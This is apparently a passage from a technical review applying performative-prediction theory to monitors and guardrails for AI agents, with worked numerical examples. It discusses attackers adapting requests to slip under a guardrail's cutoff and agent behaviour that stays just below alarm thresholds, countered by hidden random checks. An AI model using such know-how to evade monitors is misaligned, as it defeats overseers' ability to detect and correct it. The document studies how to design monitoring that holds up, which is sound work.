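Their toy example shows why this makes alarms a poor guide to when to retry. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. A monitor that flags every hard task catches 90% of all failures, but a retry fixes only 10% of those. The monitor misses the failures on easy tasks, where a retry works 90% of the time.

Vasudev and colleagues tested their critic on steps from only 21 tasks, so its AUROC of 0.94 may largely reflect task difficulty. That would help explain why the critic did little better than random intervention, although nobody has checked.

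Both critiques recommend comparing failed and successful runs of the same task, and comparing each monitor with scores computed without using the run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues add that a monitor should use only information available at the time. For example, a test that stops "a quarter of the way through" a run reveals the run's total length. Shi and Assunção recommend judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and giving competing methods the same number of attempts.

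In replayed runs, stopping apparent failures early let an agent solve more tasks within a fixed budget only if the monitor's AUROC within tasks reached about 0.84 to 0.93. That calculation counts only computing time, so a less accurate monitor could still be worth using when failures are dangerous.

### Retraining a monitor on runs it has changed

Intervention also changes the records that developers use to train the next monitor. Suppose a certain kind of run fails 90% of the time without help and 20% with it. If the monitor predicts a failure probability of θ and intervenes with that same probability, the failure rate is 0.9 − 0.7θ. Developers who retrain the monitor to predict the observed failure rate get

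θ(next) = 0.9 − 0.7θ.

Starting from 0.9, the next predictions are 0.27, 0.71 and 0.40, and they eventually settle at 0.53. The monitor is then accurate, because 53% of runs fail. But if it always intervened, only 20% would fail. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that accurate forecasts are always achievable, however predictions influence outcomes, but often undesirable.

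Developers can avoid this problem by recording each intervention and estimating failure rates separately for runs with and without one. The records would have to include some comparable runs in which the monitor did not intervene.

### Guardrails and the inputs they provoke

A guardrail is a filter that blocks harmful requests or actions. Once it is in use, people who want to get past it change what they send, and developers then retrain it on the new requests. *Performative Scenario Optimization* analyses this loop with a chance constraint, which limits how often the guardrail may fail:

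Pr[g(θ, z) ≤ limit] ≥ 1 − α, with z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ stands for the guardrail's settings, z is a request, g measures how badly the guardrail handles it, and α is the tolerated share of failures. Developers want the lowest-cost settings that meet the constraint.

Suppose a guardrail gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100 and blocks those at or above a cutoff. Developers want the highest cutoff that lets through no more than 5% of harmful requests, so that they block as few harmless ones as possible. When the cutoff is c, people adapt until 5% of harmful requests score below 20 + 0.5c. Developers then retrain, which gives

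c(next) = 20 + 0.5c.

The cutoff starts at 60, then moves to 50, 45 and 42.5, approaching 40. Each new cutoff meets the constraint on the old requests but breaks it once people adapt. At 40, the constraint still holds after people adapt. The paper calls such a point self-consistent, which is performative stability with a constraint added. The guardrail at that point has the lowest cost of all those that meet the constraint on the data it brings about.

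As in the basic theory, the paper's condition for convergence is that retraining is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two guardrails by at most some number K below 1. In the example, K is 0.5. K is larger when requests respond more strongly to the guardrail, and smaller when the objective is more strongly convex or when some guardrail can meet the constraint with a margin. If 5% of harmful requests ended up more than 5 points below the cutoff wherever it was set, K would be 1, and the cutoff would fall by 5 points every round until the guardrail blocked everything.

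Developers rarely know D(θ), so in the paper's method they collect a sample of requests under the current guardrail and choose the cheapest guardrail that handles every sampled request correctly. For a guardrail with a single setting, 90 requests are enough for 99% confidence that the chosen guardrail would mishandle at most 5% of similar requests. This guarantee covers requests sent under the old guardrail, and extends to those sent under the new one only once the loop has settled.

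The paper illustrates the method with a simulated filter that draws a straight boundary between harmful and harmless requests, each represented by a list of numbers. The filter and the requests settled after a few rounds. But the formula for the attackers' response moves harmful requests further onto the side the filter blocks, which makes them easier to catch. The simulation shows that such a loop can converge, but it is not evidence that the filter would withstand real attackers.

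### Hard thresholds and randomized checks

*Performative Scenario Optimization* proves that a self-consistent guardrail exists under the assumption that no requests lie exactly at the cutoff. People who know the cutoff may aim just below it, and a small change in the cutoff can then affect many requests at once.

A hard alarm threshold causes a similar jump. If the monitor in the earlier example intervenes only above a predicted failure rate of 50%, a tiny change in its prediction can switch the help on or off. As with Hudson's hospital, the prediction then alternates between 20% and 90% with each retraining, and no prediction is stable. If a monitor handles many kinds of runs with different scores, the jumps may average out.

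Randomizing the response could remove the jump and create a stable prediction, but retraining may not reach it. This is an inference that nobody has tested on agents. Suppose the probability of intervening rises steadily from zero at a predicted failure rate of 40% to one at 60%. A stable prediction then exists at about 51%, but the feedback has a slope of −3.5 there, so retraining overshoots and moves away. Retraining would settle on the stable prediction only if the slope were between −1 and 0, which requires the probability to rise over a range wider than 70 percentage points.

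Randomization can also show whether alarms help. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random and testing whether outcomes differ between the groups. For agents, developers could randomly withhold some alarms. If m is the average of the two groups' success rates and Δ is the difference between them, the formula for the number of runs needed in each group is

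n = 3.84 × 2m(1 − m)/Δ².

For a drop from 64% to 38%, like MiniMax-M2.1's on HotPotQA, this gives about 29 runs per group. For a rise from 5.8% to 8.6%, like Qwen-3-8B's on ALFWorld, it gives about 655. At these sizes, the test has only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference, and raising that to 80% takes roughly twice as many runs. A small trial can therefore reveal a large harm but not a modest benefit. Withholding alarms about dangerous actions would be acceptable only in a copy of the environment.

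Random checks could also find behaviour that stays just below an alarm threshold. If reviewers inspect a random 10% of runs that triggered no alarm, and recognise the behaviour when they see it, they have an 88% chance of catching a habit that appears in 20 runs. The agent should not see these checks while it works. When the software in Vasudev and colleagues' experiments intervened at a random 20% of steps, Qwen-3-8B's success on HotPotQA fell from 57% to 48%.
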